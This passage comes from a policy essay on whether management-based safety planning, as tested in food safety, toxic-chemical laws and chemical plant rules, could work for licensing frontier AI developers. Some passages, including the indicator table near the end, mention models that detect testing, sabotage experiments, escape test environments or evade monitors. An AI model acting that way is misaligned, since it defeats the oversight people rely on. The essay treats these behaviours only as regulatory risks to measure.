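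Coglianese and Lazer also suggest, in a footnote, that planning can work by directing managers' attention to problems they have been neglecting. A company content with results that seem good enough may never have considered a given safety measure. Employees may also find rules reasonable if their own company wrote them. The mining study supports this only in part, because workers accepted safety measures they had helped to design but often resented those that head office imposed.

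A third reply is that a department created to satisfy the law can gain influence inside the company. *Strength of a Weak State* describes how middle managers came to justify the offices that American employers had created in response to federal employment law as good for loyalty and productivity. Employers kept adopting these offices even after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. An AI developer's safety staff might become similarly hard to remove, and a legal duty would give them something to cite when colleagues wanted to release a model sooner. But an office's survival does not show that it does any good, and safety staff who have to justify their work as good for business may drop the parts that are not.

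Research on discrimination also suggests which duties have real effects. Krieger and colleagues note that agreements with tangible goals and timetables, for which employers were accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. By analogy, a developer's promise to complete a named security measure before training its next model should be more effective than a promise to take appropriate precautions.

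These replies give good reason to think that planning can reduce harm, but not that it will do so dependably. Coglianese and Nash reach a similar view about pollution in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They think such strategies deserve more use, but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to be the main way to protect the environment.

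### AI developers in a race

Which scenario fits a frontier AI developer probably depends on the hazard. A developer has strong commercial reasons to stop competitors from stealing its models, so much of its security work belongs in scenario A or B. So does its work to prevent faults that would annoy paying customers. In these cases, a planning duty might be enough to make a distracted company act in its own interest.

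A developer has less incentive to fix a hazard when the fix requires a long delay and most of the harm would fall on other people. The developer bears the whole cost of the delay, but in a catastrophe it could lose no more than it owns. This is scenario D, and competition makes it worse. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the delay might cost the developer $400 million instead of $150 million. A P2 of $200 million, which was enough to get the hazard fixed before, would then be too low, and the developer would pay the penalty and release the model. Competition can also make planning more expensive, because the analysis takes time as well as money.

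A rule that applied to every developer could ease this pressure. If the rival had to look for the same hazard and fix it, the developer would lose fewer customers by waiting. The rule would not help against a competitor in a country without it, or one whose model did not have the hazard.

These companies may also act in better faith than the model assumes. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack suggest that developers sometimes look for dangers and act on or disclose them without the threat of a penalty. But the public hears about the cases that companies choose to reveal, so these examples are weak evidence of how often developers keep quiet.

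A licence would largely solve the problem of developers not planning at all. If a developer could not train a model without an accepted plan, P1 would be the loss of its frontier business. The developer could still search selectively for hazards or hide what it found. The threat of losing the licence would also raise P2, but it would give the developer more reason to keep outsiders from learning of a hazard.

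### What whistleblowers can change

Employees may be the only people outside management who know what a risk analysis found. Coglianese and Lazer list whistleblower protection among the ways to make planning transparent, along with independent measurement and penalties for falsifying data.

In the worked example, the developer hid the hazard because it had only a 4% chance of paying the $1 billion fine. If legal protection made employees more willing to speak up and raised that chance above 15%, fixing the hazard would become cheaper than hiding it. But planning would then be worth −$20 million again, and the developer would prefer not to look for hazards. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside a strong planning duty. Employees can also report that a company skipped an analysis or steered it away from an awkward question, if the law specifies clearly what the analysis must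 cover.

California's new protections are narrow, but they cover the safety staff, who would often know if the company had left a hazard out of its plan. The narrow coverage matters more when a company writes an honest plan and then does not follow it, since the people who notice may work outside the safety teams.

Legal protection can also exist only on paper. The harassment policy that satisfied the court gave the employee a formal way to complain, but she and several colleagues were too afraid to use it. Staff at AI developers would need a way to report concerns that bypasses the managers responsible for the release, and some reason to believe that using it would not end their careers.

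## Results in food safety and toxic chemicals

Theory cannot show whether firms required to write a plan will also act on it. Food safety and toxic chemicals are good places to look for evidence because the harm is frequent enough to count. Coglianese and Lazer cite an official estimate from the late 1990s that unsafe food caused 76 million illnesses and about 5,000 deaths a year in the United States. Factories routinely release toxic chemicals, and many must report how much they release.

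It is harder to show that a planning duty caused an improvement. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at plants under the duty with the change over the same years at similar plants outside it. If chemical releases fell by 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, the estimated effect of the duty is a reduction of ten percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the duty. Much of the evidence on food safety has no comparison group.

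### Meat and poultry

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the USDA found that the share of samples contaminated with Salmonella fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, after meat and poultry plants adopted HACCP in the late 1990s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also recorded that the combined incidence of illness from the seven food-borne bacteria it tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

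Neither figure shows how much of the fall HACCP caused. Every federally inspected plant came under the rule within a few years, so there were no similar American plants to compare them with. Large buyers might have demanded cleaner meat anyway. The rule's effect on illness is even harder to isolate, because people also catch these bacteria from eggs, vegetables and their own kitchens. For fish, the FDA did not track bacteria. It found that plants had become more sanitary, but it did not find out whether fewer people fell ill.

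According to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which is critical of HACCP rules, the USDA estimated that the rules would cost industry $2.2 billion over 20 years and admitted that it lacked the knowledge to predict their effect on illness.

### Bacterial limits alongside the plans

Even if the new meat rules caused the whole fall in Salmonella, planning may not have been the reason. The same rules set a Salmonella standard and threatened to close plants that kept failing it. The USDA took its samples between 1998 and 2001, when it was still enforcing that standard or defending it in court, so plants had a strong reason to meet a numerical target. Planning may have helped them meet it, but the figures cannot separate the effect of planning from that of the standard.

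The standard lost most of its force in 2001, when a court ruled against it in *Supreme Beef v. USDA*. The USDA kept testing, but it could no longer close a plant solely for failing. A failure instead gave it a reason to examine the plant's HACCP plan more closely.

In August 2024 the department proposed a binding limit for poultry, which would have kept certain raw chicken and turkey products off the market if they contained too much Salmonella and at least one of the types most dangerous to people. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025. For most raw poultry, the department still relied on plants' own plans and on tests that could show a plan was failing but could not by themselves stop sales.

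### Fruit juice

The best evidence on food comes from juice, which the FDA brought under HACCP in 2001. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) applied difference-in-differences to CDC records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. It found that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice, and that its benefits compared well with its estimated cost.

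The FDA had expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, according to the Mercatus Center. At that price, each illness avoided would cost between $45,000 and $50,000. That is a lot for a mild stomach illness, but the strain of E. coli behind a 1996 juice outbreak can cause kidney failure.

Mercatus concludes that, for juice, "the solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization". This is a little unfair, since HACCP was responsible wherever a juice maker began pasteurising to comply with it. But the rule also required processors to cut the most important germ in their juice by a factor of 100,000, and heating is the obvious way to do that. Minor and Parrett therefore measured the combined effect of a planning duty, a performance standard and a remedy that everyone already knew about. A government that knew the remedy could perhaps have ordered pasteurisation directly, without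 the paperwork.

A separate FDA rule may also explain some of the fall. Buzby and Crutchfield report that the rule, completed in July 1998, required warning labels on juice that had not been pasteurised or otherwise treated. The labels came in near the start of Minor and Parrett's data, so they would distort the result only if their effect grew over time, for example if shops and customers gradually turned away from untreated juice. Illness from juice also tends to come in occasional outbreaks, so one bad year could shift the estimate considerably.

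### Massachusetts and its neighbours

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act provides better evidence of what planning does when firms have no duty to carry out their plans.

Between 1990 and 1999, firms in Massachusetts cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% and their toxic emissions by 87%. These reductions beat the national average, and the state credited the Act with at least part of them. However, Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable planning law. Some other factor may have contributed to reductions across the region.

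The gap between the two Massachusetts figures is also a reason for caution. The Act aims to reduce chemical use, but if use fell by 41% and emissions by 87%, emissions per pound of chemical used fell by more than three quarters. Some of that drop could have come from better housekeeping that the plans recommended, but some probably came from capturing or treating waste, which other environmental laws already required of many plants.

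### Fourteen states compared

Massachusetts was one of many states to adopt management-based rules for toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared the 14 states that adopted such rules in the 1990s with states that did not. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database where plants must report their releases of a listed chemical if they use or make more than a set amount of it.

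Plants under the rules cut their total releases more than plants elsewhere did. Coglianese and Nash, describing her earlier work on the same laws, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants. Plants under the rules were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means reducing the amount of toxic waste they create instead of treating it afterwards.

The finding on source reduction makes it more plausible that planning caused the fall, because it identifies something the plants did differently. A separate study, *The Impact of Pollution Prevention*, estimated the effect of such projects by comparing each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant and with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year. Changing the raw materials had a large effect,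 but better inventory control had no detectable effect, so a plan made up of inventory controls could look thorough without reducing releases.

Bennear's evidence for a planning duty is the strongest available, because it has a comparison group and concerns actual legal duties to plan. But states choose whether to pass such laws, and those that did may have been changing in other ways that also reduced pollution. Coglianese and Nash also note that a plant can escape the duty by cutting its use of a chemical to just below the threshold, without much reducing the danger. If it then stops reporting that chemical, its recorded releases drop to zero while its real ones barely change. Bennear looked for this by checking whether plants under the rules reported fewer chemicals.

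### Technical help, fees and penalties

State governments have also tried to reduce toxic releases by helping firms or monitoring them more closely. Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, studied 38 state pollution prevention programmes, which offered technical advice, education, grants and awards, charged fees for filing reports, and penalised plants that failed to report. Some states also had planning duties, but these measures are separate from them, so Bui's results are better evidence about what might support a planning duty than about the duty itself.

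Bui used 7,157 factories that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory every year from 1988 to 2003. Their releases averaged about 252,000 pounds a year, which gives a rough scale for Bennear's 60,000 pounds. Because states started their programmes in different years, Bui could compare factories in states that had a programme with those in states that did not have one yet.

Average releases were 40% lower after a state adopted a programme. When Bui controlled for national trends and lasting differences between factories, the estimated reduction fell to about 12%. The simple before-and-after comparison therefore overstated the programmes' effect more than threefold. The Salmonella figures for meat also come from a simple before-and-after comparison.

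The effect was about 24% in states that adopted a programme before 1990. In states that adopted one later, it was about 5%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Bui suspects that factories in the later states may already have picked up the best ideas from elsewhere by the time those states acted. Bui and Kapon (2011) tested this idea in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a revised version of the study with 6,486 factories. They estimated that state programmes cut releases by 11% to 15% overall, and again found no significant direct effect in the late-adopting states. But a factory's releases fell as more factories in the same industry in other states gained access to technical help or education. Being in the same industry mattered much more than being in a neighbouring state.

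If they are right, the 12% figure is too low, because the comparison factories were benefiting too. But the largest effect in the study, found in the early-adopting states, may be unreliable. Bui's data begin in 1988, and those states had all acted by the end of 1989, so she had at most one year of figures from before its state acted for any factory there.

Among the individual programmes, technical help and education reduced releases the most. Penalties for not reporting had little effect, except on chemicals whose release officials could easily monitor. Reported releases went up in states that charged filing fees. Bui thinks this probably reflects a change in how factories reported rather than an increase in pollution.

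Even the finding about technical help depends on which chemicals are counted. When Bui counted every chemical, factories in early-adopting states with technical help initially reported higher releases. When she excluded chemicals that the Clean Air Act already regulates, the help was followed by lower releases in those states. In the revised study by Bui and Kapon, releases appeared to rise by 16.5% after adoption in states with a numerical reduction target, but this strange result also disappeared when they excluded the Clean Air Act chemicals. They had also found that the federal database mislabelled many of those chemicals. The general finding that the programmes reduced releases held after these changes, but the more detailed findings deserve less confidence.

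### Releases that only the factory can measure

A more basic problem with all the studies that use the Toxics Release Inventory is that factories supply the figures themselves and officials mostly cannot check them. A factory that wants to look good under a new law can change how it estimates its releases.

This could bias the results in either direction. A planning law that makes a factory trace a chemical through every stage of production may uncover uncounted leaks, which would raise the reported figure even if the factory is getting cleaner. Bui suggests that closer scrutiny could also lead a factory to over-report, since over-reporting is less likely to be penalised than under-reporting. She argues that any regulation of toxic releases should improve officials' ability to check the figures.

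The evidence on food has the opposite strengths. Its measurements are more trustworthy because USDA staff took the meat samples and the CDC's illness figures did not come from the food companies, but only the juice study had a comparison group. It is mildly reassuring that both sets of studies found improvements despite having such different flaws. The meat plants may still have improved anyway, and some of the chemical plants may have improved mainly on paper.

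### Why the gains are hard to rely on

When Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies were too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental policy, they were drawing partly on four studies. Bennear's was the most favourable, and the only one about a legal duty to plan. The results of the others were mixed:

- Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those factories reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at factories without such systems. They reported no greater progress on air and water pollution, which the law already regulated.
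- Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary programme for metal finishers that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1998. About 300 firms joined and could show large improvements since 1992, but many of these had happened before the programme existed.
- Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied an EPA campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston. The water became much cleaner, but they attributed a large part of the improvement to inspections and enforcement.

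The review grew out of a workshop, where many participants thought the largest environmental gains require a company to spend heavily or change its business strategy. They doubted that planning alone would persuade a company to do either. Several also thought management-based strategies work best, or only, when firms expect something worse if they fail. The metal finishers, for example, seem to have joined their programme partly to head off tougher water rules the EPA had proposed in 1995.

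*Flexible Environmental Regulation* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2012) reviewed several kinds of flexible rules, including management-based ones, and found that many work sometimes and to some degree. It left open whether gains that were "marginal and at times only potential" justified using such rules more.

These judgements are about pollution, where governments have good alternatives, such as measuring what comes out of a chimney or ordering a factory to install a filter. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation does not have to be perfect where the alternatives are no better, and frontier AI may well be such a case. That is an argument for trying a planning duty on AI developers despite the modest results elsewhere, but it gives no reason to expect better results.

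### What could carry over to AI developers

The results for toxic chemicals depend heavily on savings, since a factory that uses less solvent spends less on buying and disposing of it. Some AI safety work might also pay for itself, but months of extra testing for deception before a release would usually only add costs. The toxics studies are therefore weak evidence of whether developers would do that testing if they were only required to plan.

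Food plants are a closer match because HACCP makes them carry out their plans whether or not it saves money. The juice result suggests that such a duty can work when the remedy is well known and somebody can check whether it worked. Some AI hazards meet both conditions. For example, developers already know a good deal about how to limit access to model files, and an outside expert can test whether the limits hold. But there is no equivalent of pasteurisation for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and requiring developers to carry out a plan helps much less when nobody knows what the plan should contain.

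Bui found that fines for not reporting worked where officials had another way to find out. This probably applies to AI developers too, because it depends on what officials can see and has little to do with chemistry. If a developer's model breaks into another company's computers, the developer has to assume that the victim may notice. But if a model sabotages an experiment on the developer's own computers, outsiders may never know, so a fine for not reporting it would probably change little unless inspectors or employees could reveal it.

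The spread of good practice is more encouraging. Factories seem to have learned from others in their industry, helped by government programmes that passed on what worked. A regulator that read every frontier developer's safety plan could do something similar, as long as it protected trade secrets. Officials could advise factories on established ways of using fewer chemicals, but an AI regulator would have less to pass on at first because it would be learning many of the methods from the companies it advised.

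The effects may also fade. Bui found that some of the early reductions weakened over time, and she suggests that factories may have relaxed when the stricter regulation they feared did not come. AI developers are now writing safety plans while Congress considers bills that would let the government block their models. If those bills fail and stricter regulation seems less likely, developers could give the plans less attention, even if the law still requires them.

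Nobody will be able to evaluate an AI licence the way Bennear and Bui evaluated the state programmes, because it took thousands of factories to detect a 12% effect and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A regulator could instead count smaller failures within each company, such as security breaches, safeguards that testers defeat and models that escape from test environments. Those counts would be useful, and if developers had to report them in a standard form, outsiders could see whether they were falling. But a 12% cut in toxic releases is worth having because each pound of a chemical does some harm. The main purpose of an AI licence would be to prevent a disaster that may never have happened before, and a company could have fewer small failures without making that disaster much less likely.

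## Results where the harm is a rare disaster

The worst harms from frontier AI would be rare, sudden and very large, more like chemical explosions than food poisoning. Inspectors can test meat for Salmonella every month, but a country's chemical industry may run for decades without a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. The US rules for chemical plants are therefore a closer precedent for an AI licence than the rules for meat, but they are harder to evaluate.

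### How process safety management works

Suppose a refinery covered by OSHA's PSM standard has a tower that heats a flammable liquid to separate its lighter parts from its heavier ones. The refinery first gathers information on the chemicals, the equipment and the tower's safe operating limits.

A team then carries out a process hazard analysis. At least one member must have experience of that process. In one common method, the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if there were too much, too little or none of something. Too much liquid in the tower, for example, might spill into pipes built only for vapour. The team lists what could cause that, what would stop it and how bad it would be, and then recommends improvements. The refinery must deal with the recommendations promptly and update the analysis at least every five years.

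Next, the refinery writes procedures for starting, running and shutting down the tower. They set out the tower's operating limits and what operators must do if it goes outside them.

The step called management of change applies whenever the refinery wants to alter its chemicals, equipment or procedures, unless it is replacing a part with an identical one. Staff must first review how the change affects safety, then update the procedures and tell the workers. The 1974 disaster at Flixborough, England, shows why this matters. The plant had bypassed a faulty reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people.

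The refinery must start investigating within 48 hours of any event that caused a catastrophic release, or any near miss that could reasonably have caused one. It must also correct any deficiencies found in its compliance audit, which takes place every three years.

In 1996, EPA issued a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, to protect the public and the environment rather than workers, whom OSHA's rule covers. For the most hazardous processes, EPA's prevention requirements are "fundamentally identical" to PSM, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Plants must also work out their worst possible release, plan for emergencies, and send EPA a summary that includes their accidents over the past five years.

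PSM imposes no such duty to report accidents, so most of what is known about accidents at these plants comes from EPA's programme, which began several years after PSM.

### Accidents before and after the rules

OSHA predicted that PSM would cut accidents by 80% within five years. EPA thought this optimistic and assumed 50%, then added another 25 percentage points for its own RMP rule. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) describe these forecasts in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*. They call EPA's figure a very rough estimate and attribute this to the lack of data at the time.

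Coglianese and Lazer cite an analysis in which damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. They warn in a footnote that their before-and-after figures do not control for other influences. The dates are a particular problem because neither rule was fully in force for most of the period. PSM arrived halfway through that period and plants had until May 1997 to finish their first round of hazard analyses, while EPA's programme did not take effect until 1999.

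A few accidents can also determine the trend in a figure like this. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people and cost more than $1 billion. Starting or ending the comparison near a loss that large could change the result a lot. Damage claims are also a poor measure of danger, because a release of poison gas like the one at Bhopal can kill thousands of people while doing little damage to property.

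Kleindorfer and colleagues had better data, following 10,446 plants that sent plans to EPA in both 1999–2000 and 2004–05. Each plan listed five years of accidents, so the first set of plans roughly covers the years before EPA's programme took effect and the second covers the years after.

Reported accidents fell significantly, by close to the 25% that EPA had credited to its programme. But the fall was mainly in accidents that injured employees and contractors. Accidents that caused harm outside the plant were as common as before, and accidents in general were no less severe. This is disappointing for a programme meant mainly to protect the public.

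The result may be slightly better than it looks, because the plants held larger stocks of dangerous chemicals by the second period. EPA's *Accident Epidemiology*, the agency's summary of the study, highlights that accidents fell while hazard and the economy grew. But Kleindorfer and colleagues think plants may have become stricter about what counted as a reportable injury, which would explain at least some of the fall.

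An earlier episode shows how much record-keeping can affect recorded injury rates. In the mid-1980s OSHA began to enforce its injury-recording rules more strictly and imposed record fines. Between 1985 and 1988 the recorded rate of injury and illness among makers of organic chemicals rose by almost half. At least part of that increase was probably due to more complete recording rather than more dangerous factories.

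The study also has no comparison group, and no period without regulation, since PSM was already in force when the data began in 1994. It also leaves out plants that left the programme by removing the hazard. The number of plants filing dropped from 15,145 to 12,065 between the two rounds, largely because firms cut their stocks below the threshold or switched to safer materials. Some waterworks, for example, stopped using chlorine gas, which removed the risk of releasing it. This may have been one of the programme's most useful effects, although some of the missing plants may have failed to file. An AI licence could work in a similar way if it led a developer to leave dangerous biology research out of a model's training data.

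### Where both rules stand in 2026

EPA added requirements to its programme in 2017, repealed most of the new prevention duties in 2019 and added more in 2024. The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical manufacturers to study whether they could use safer technology, and some of them to adopt at least one practicable improvement. It also requires plants to hire third-party auditors after an accident. Most of the 2024 duties are due to start in May 2027.

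In February 2026, EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken many of these requirements, and it estimates that the changes would save about $240 million a year. Existing plants would no longer have to do the technology study. EPA would either scrap the third-party audits or keep them for ten years at plants with two or more accidents in five years.

EPA cites another falling trend to support the proposal. Plants in the programme reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. There were fewer plants by 2023, but the number of accidents per plant still fell by about 41%. EPA takes this as a sign that many plants already had successful prevention programmes. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, objects in *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) that the fall came before the 2024 duties took effect, so it cannot show whether those duties are necessary.

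The objection is right about what the new duties would achieve. The trend gives some support to EPA's claim that the older duties were enough, but only for ordinary accidents. A single injury that needs medical treatment can make an accident reportable, so the number of reportable accidents could fall by half while the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same.

For its 2019 revision, EPA also looked at states and localities that already required something like the technology study and found that their accident rates were no lower than the national rate. In 2022 it proposed bringing the requirement back, drawing partly on New Jersey's experience. The accident data seem thin enough for successive administrations to reach opposite conclusions.

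Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and a final rule was likely later in the year. PSM has hardly changed since 1992. OSHA has a revision on its agenda, but Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* lists it as a long-term action, which means the agency expects to take no new step on it within 12 months.

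### Texas City, where the paperwork existed

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. PSM had applied to the refinery for more than a decade. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, published its report on the causes in 2007.

Workers were restarting a separation tower after maintenance, and for hours they pumped liquid in without drawing any off. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its gauge covered only about the bottom ten feet. When the tower was nearly full, the gauge showed less than ten feet of liquid and a falling level. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into the vapour pipe and shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, forming a vapour cloud that ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers that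 BP had put close to the unit.

Several parts of PSM should have caught this. The unit's hazard analyses had not adequately addressed overfilling. The start-up procedures were out of date, and operators had come to believe they did not have to follow them. Staff had already reported that the gauge was faulty, but the start-up went ahead. Most of the tower's recent start-ups had also produced abnormally high liquid levels, and the stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Properly investigating these events could have revealed the danger.

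The CSB found a "check the box" mentality at the refinery, where staff signed off on safety requirements they had not met. Managers had plenty of warning, including a prediction in the site's own safety plan for 2005 that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. The CSB blamed failures at every level of BP, including cost-cutting and pressure to keep producing.

Carolyn Merritt, then chair of the CSB, said that existing rules would probably have prevented the explosion if BP had followed them. Supporters of management-based regulation can fairly blame poor enforcement, but PSM is hard to enforce because an inspector has to judge whether people are thinking carefully about hazards, year after year. Checking whether a stack has a flare is much easier. OSHA had cited the refinery over a similar stack in 1992, under its previous owner, but dropped the citation in a settlement.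 An order to replace the stacks might have saved more lives than all of the refinery's safety planning.

### West, Texas, where the chemical was not on the list

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

The depot had sent EPA a risk management plan for anhydrous ammonia, another chemical it stored. Neither EPA's list nor OSHA's included ammonium nitrate, so the company had no duty under either rule to analyse what a fire might do to it. The company kept the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins in a building without sprinklers. According to the CSB's 2016 report, the firefighters did not know enough about the danger of an explosion. The CSB could not determine how the fire started. Federal fire investigators later concluded that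 it was arson, but that does not explain why the fire could destroy part of a town.

The Clean Air Act also imposes a general duty to operate safely, which covers more than the listed chemicals. But a small company can easily overlook a general duty when it has no plan to file and expects no inspector. The explosion led to a presidential order on chemical safety, which led to EPA's 2017 amendments. Thirteen years after the explosion, EPA's latest proposal covers 14 topics, but adding ammonium nitrate to the list is not among them.

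AI laws also rely on lists and thresholds, such as SB 53's computing threshold and its few kinds of catastrophic event. A developer could plan thoroughly for cyberattacks and biological weapons and still miss a danger that the law does not mention, or one from a model below the threshold. The law needs some lists and thresholds so that companies know whether it applies to them. But once a company needs a licence, the conditions could require it to treat the legal list as a minimum and look for other dangers in every model it trains.

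### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and poured oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. That October, the US government ordered offshore oil and gas operators to adopt safety and environmental management systems, which the industry had used voluntarily. The rule, known as SEMS, took effect in November 2011 and contains most of the same steps as PSM. A 2013 revision gave workers the authority to stop unsafe work. American operators can put their systems into use without approval, whereas operators in British waters first need the regulator to accept a safety case.

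Evaluations of SEMS have focused more on its design than on its effect on blowouts. In 2012 a National Academies committee advised the offshore regulator to combine inspections, audits, performance indicators and whistleblower reports rather than rely on checklists. In its 2016 report on Deepwater Horizon, the CSB criticised SEMS for requiring operators to carry out set activities without requiring them to reduce risk to any particular level. An operator could therefore complete every step and still accept too much risk, as could a developer under California's law.

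Even a perfect record since 2011 would be hard to interpret. Before Deepwater Horizon, the best-known blowout in US waters was off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969. If disasters like these happen about once every 40 years, there is roughly a two-in-three chance of going 15 years without one even if SEMS does nothing. The government also tightened its rules on well design and blowout preventers the same month it issued SEMS, so any improvement could be due to those rules.

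National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), which examined pipelines and offshore drilling, found that regulators tend to combine management-system rules with rules on specific sources of risk. As The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains, the study classifies rules by whether they address a firm's overall risk or one contributor to it, and by whether they set the means or the result. Rules like PSM and SEMS address overall risk and set the means. According to the study, they should not be called "performance-based", as they sometimes are, because they do not specify a level of safety.

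The study also acknowledges that a rule's effect on catastrophic risk is hard to determine. Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (2017), which summarizes the study, adds that regulators still need a reasoned basis for their choice. In practice, this means checking whether a rule addresses the known causes of past disasters and whether the regulator can enforce it, and not treating several years without a disaster as strong evidence that the rule works.

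### How little a few quiet years can prove

Suppose five frontier developers hold licences for four years, a total of 20 developer-years, and none causes a disaster. Let p be the chance that a given developer causes a disaster in a given year. If p is the same for every developer and every year, and outcomes are independent across developer-years, the chance of no disaster in all 20 is (1 − p)^20.

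To find the highest value of p that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, set the chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If five developers each had a 14% chance of causing a disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster in any given year would be about 53%, but there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in four years. The real risk could also be far lower, or even zero, and we cannot tell which from the record alone.

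Ruling out smaller risks takes far longer than any legislature could wait:

| Yearly risk per developer to rule out | Developer-years without a disaster | Calendar years with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 6 |
| 1% | 299 | about 60 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 600 |

It is even harder to tell whether the licence helped. Suppose that the yearly risk is 2% per developer without licensing and that a licence might halve it. The chance of four years without a disaster is 67% if the licence does nothing and 82% if it works. Someone who initially gave the licence a 50% chance of working should raise that only to 55% after four years without a disaster. At least one disaster in that time would be more informative, but they should still see a 35% chance that the licence had halved the risk.

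The assumptions probably make the record look more informative than it is. Frontier developers use similar methods and tests, so if one misses a flaw, the others may miss it too. In the extreme case, where all of them fail in a given year or none does, the record contains only four observations, and the highest yearly risk compatible with it rises from 14% to 53%. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. Four safe years with weaker models are limited evidence about the stronger models that follow, though better safeguards could lower the risk.

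Having more firms would help a regulator measure common harms more than rare disasters. EPA can learn a lot about common injuries from thousands of chemical plants. But five years without a disaster like Bhopal would rule out only a national risk above 45% a year, no matter how many plants the country has. The same limit applies to model approval, published safety plans and any other policy for preventing rare disasters, so it is no reason to prefer one of them to a management-based licence.

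### Near misses and overdue repairs

Disasters are too rare for counting them to be a useful measure of safety, so safety engineers count the smaller failures that tend to come before them. After Texas City, the CSB recommended that the industry agree on a standard set of such indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute published one with four levels in 2010. The first level covers larger accidental releases, and the second covers smaller ones. The third covers events that test a safety system, such as a relief valve opening, and the fourth covers everyday discipline, such as whether inspections and repairs are overdue.

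A disaster usually requires several safeguards to fail at once. Single failures are much more common, so a regulator can see within months whether they are increasing.

A low injury rate doesn't show that a plant is safe from disaster. In 2004 Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history, and BP's managers took this as a sign that the refinery was becoming safer. But most workplace injuries come from accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with overfilled towers. The earlier releases from the stack, the high liquid levels and the faulty gauge would have been much better warnings. Kleindorfer and colleagues likewise found that worker injuries fell at the plants they studied, while accidents that harmed people or property outside did not.

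A useful indicator for AI should therefore record the failure of something that stands between normal work and a catastrophe. Some possible counterparts are:

| Chemical plant | AI developer | How the count could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A flammable release that does not ignite | A model escapes a test environment but does little damage | It rises when the developer runs more tests or watches more closely |
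| A relief valve opens | A monitor stops a model during a harmful action | A model that evades the monitor leaves no record |
| A repair to a critical gauge is overdue | A known way around a safeguard stays open past the developer's deadline | The developer can set generous deadlines |
| Staff change equipment without a safety review | A model gets new tools or wider internal use before the required assessment | The developer can label the change as minor |

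Overdue safety work looks like the most promising measure. Each task has a due date, tasks run late often enough to be measured, and the developer can do something about them. If each developer has hundreds of safety tasks a year, a regulator could spot a backlog long before it could learn anything from the absence of disasters.

Counts of near misses are harder to interpret, because a low number can mean either that little went wrong or that nobody looked. A developer that reports twenty near misses and fixes them all may well be safer than one that reports none. If the regulator threatened to withdraw a licence whenever the count rose, staff would have a strong reason to report less. Penalising developers for hiding incidents or failing to fix their causes would be better.

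Test results can also be as misleading as the Texas City gauge if a model detects that it is being tested. Nobody can yet check AI indicators against a record of AI disasters, whereas chemical engineers can compare theirs with past explosions. Regulators would have to choose indicators by reasoning about how a disaster might start, and they could miss a cause that nobody had thought of.

The number of reported accidents also depends on what the law makes reportable. Around 2000, a single injury that needed medical treatment made a chemical accident reportable in the United States. The European Union's threshold for injuries on site was six people in hospital for at least a day. Kleindorfer and colleagues found that the American system collected about ten times as many reports from fewer than five times as many plants. California's SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging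 Face hack, is closer to the European approach. A duty to report every escape from a test environment, even if it did no damage, would give regulators far more incidents to learn from.

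## Whether inspectors and auditors can judge a firm's management

Incident reports, risk analyses, safety plans and audits are of little use to a regulator that cannot tell whether a company is well run. A management-based licence therefore depends on officials or auditors being able to judge management, which regulators in other industries have often found harder than they expected.

### Meat plants with inspectors on site

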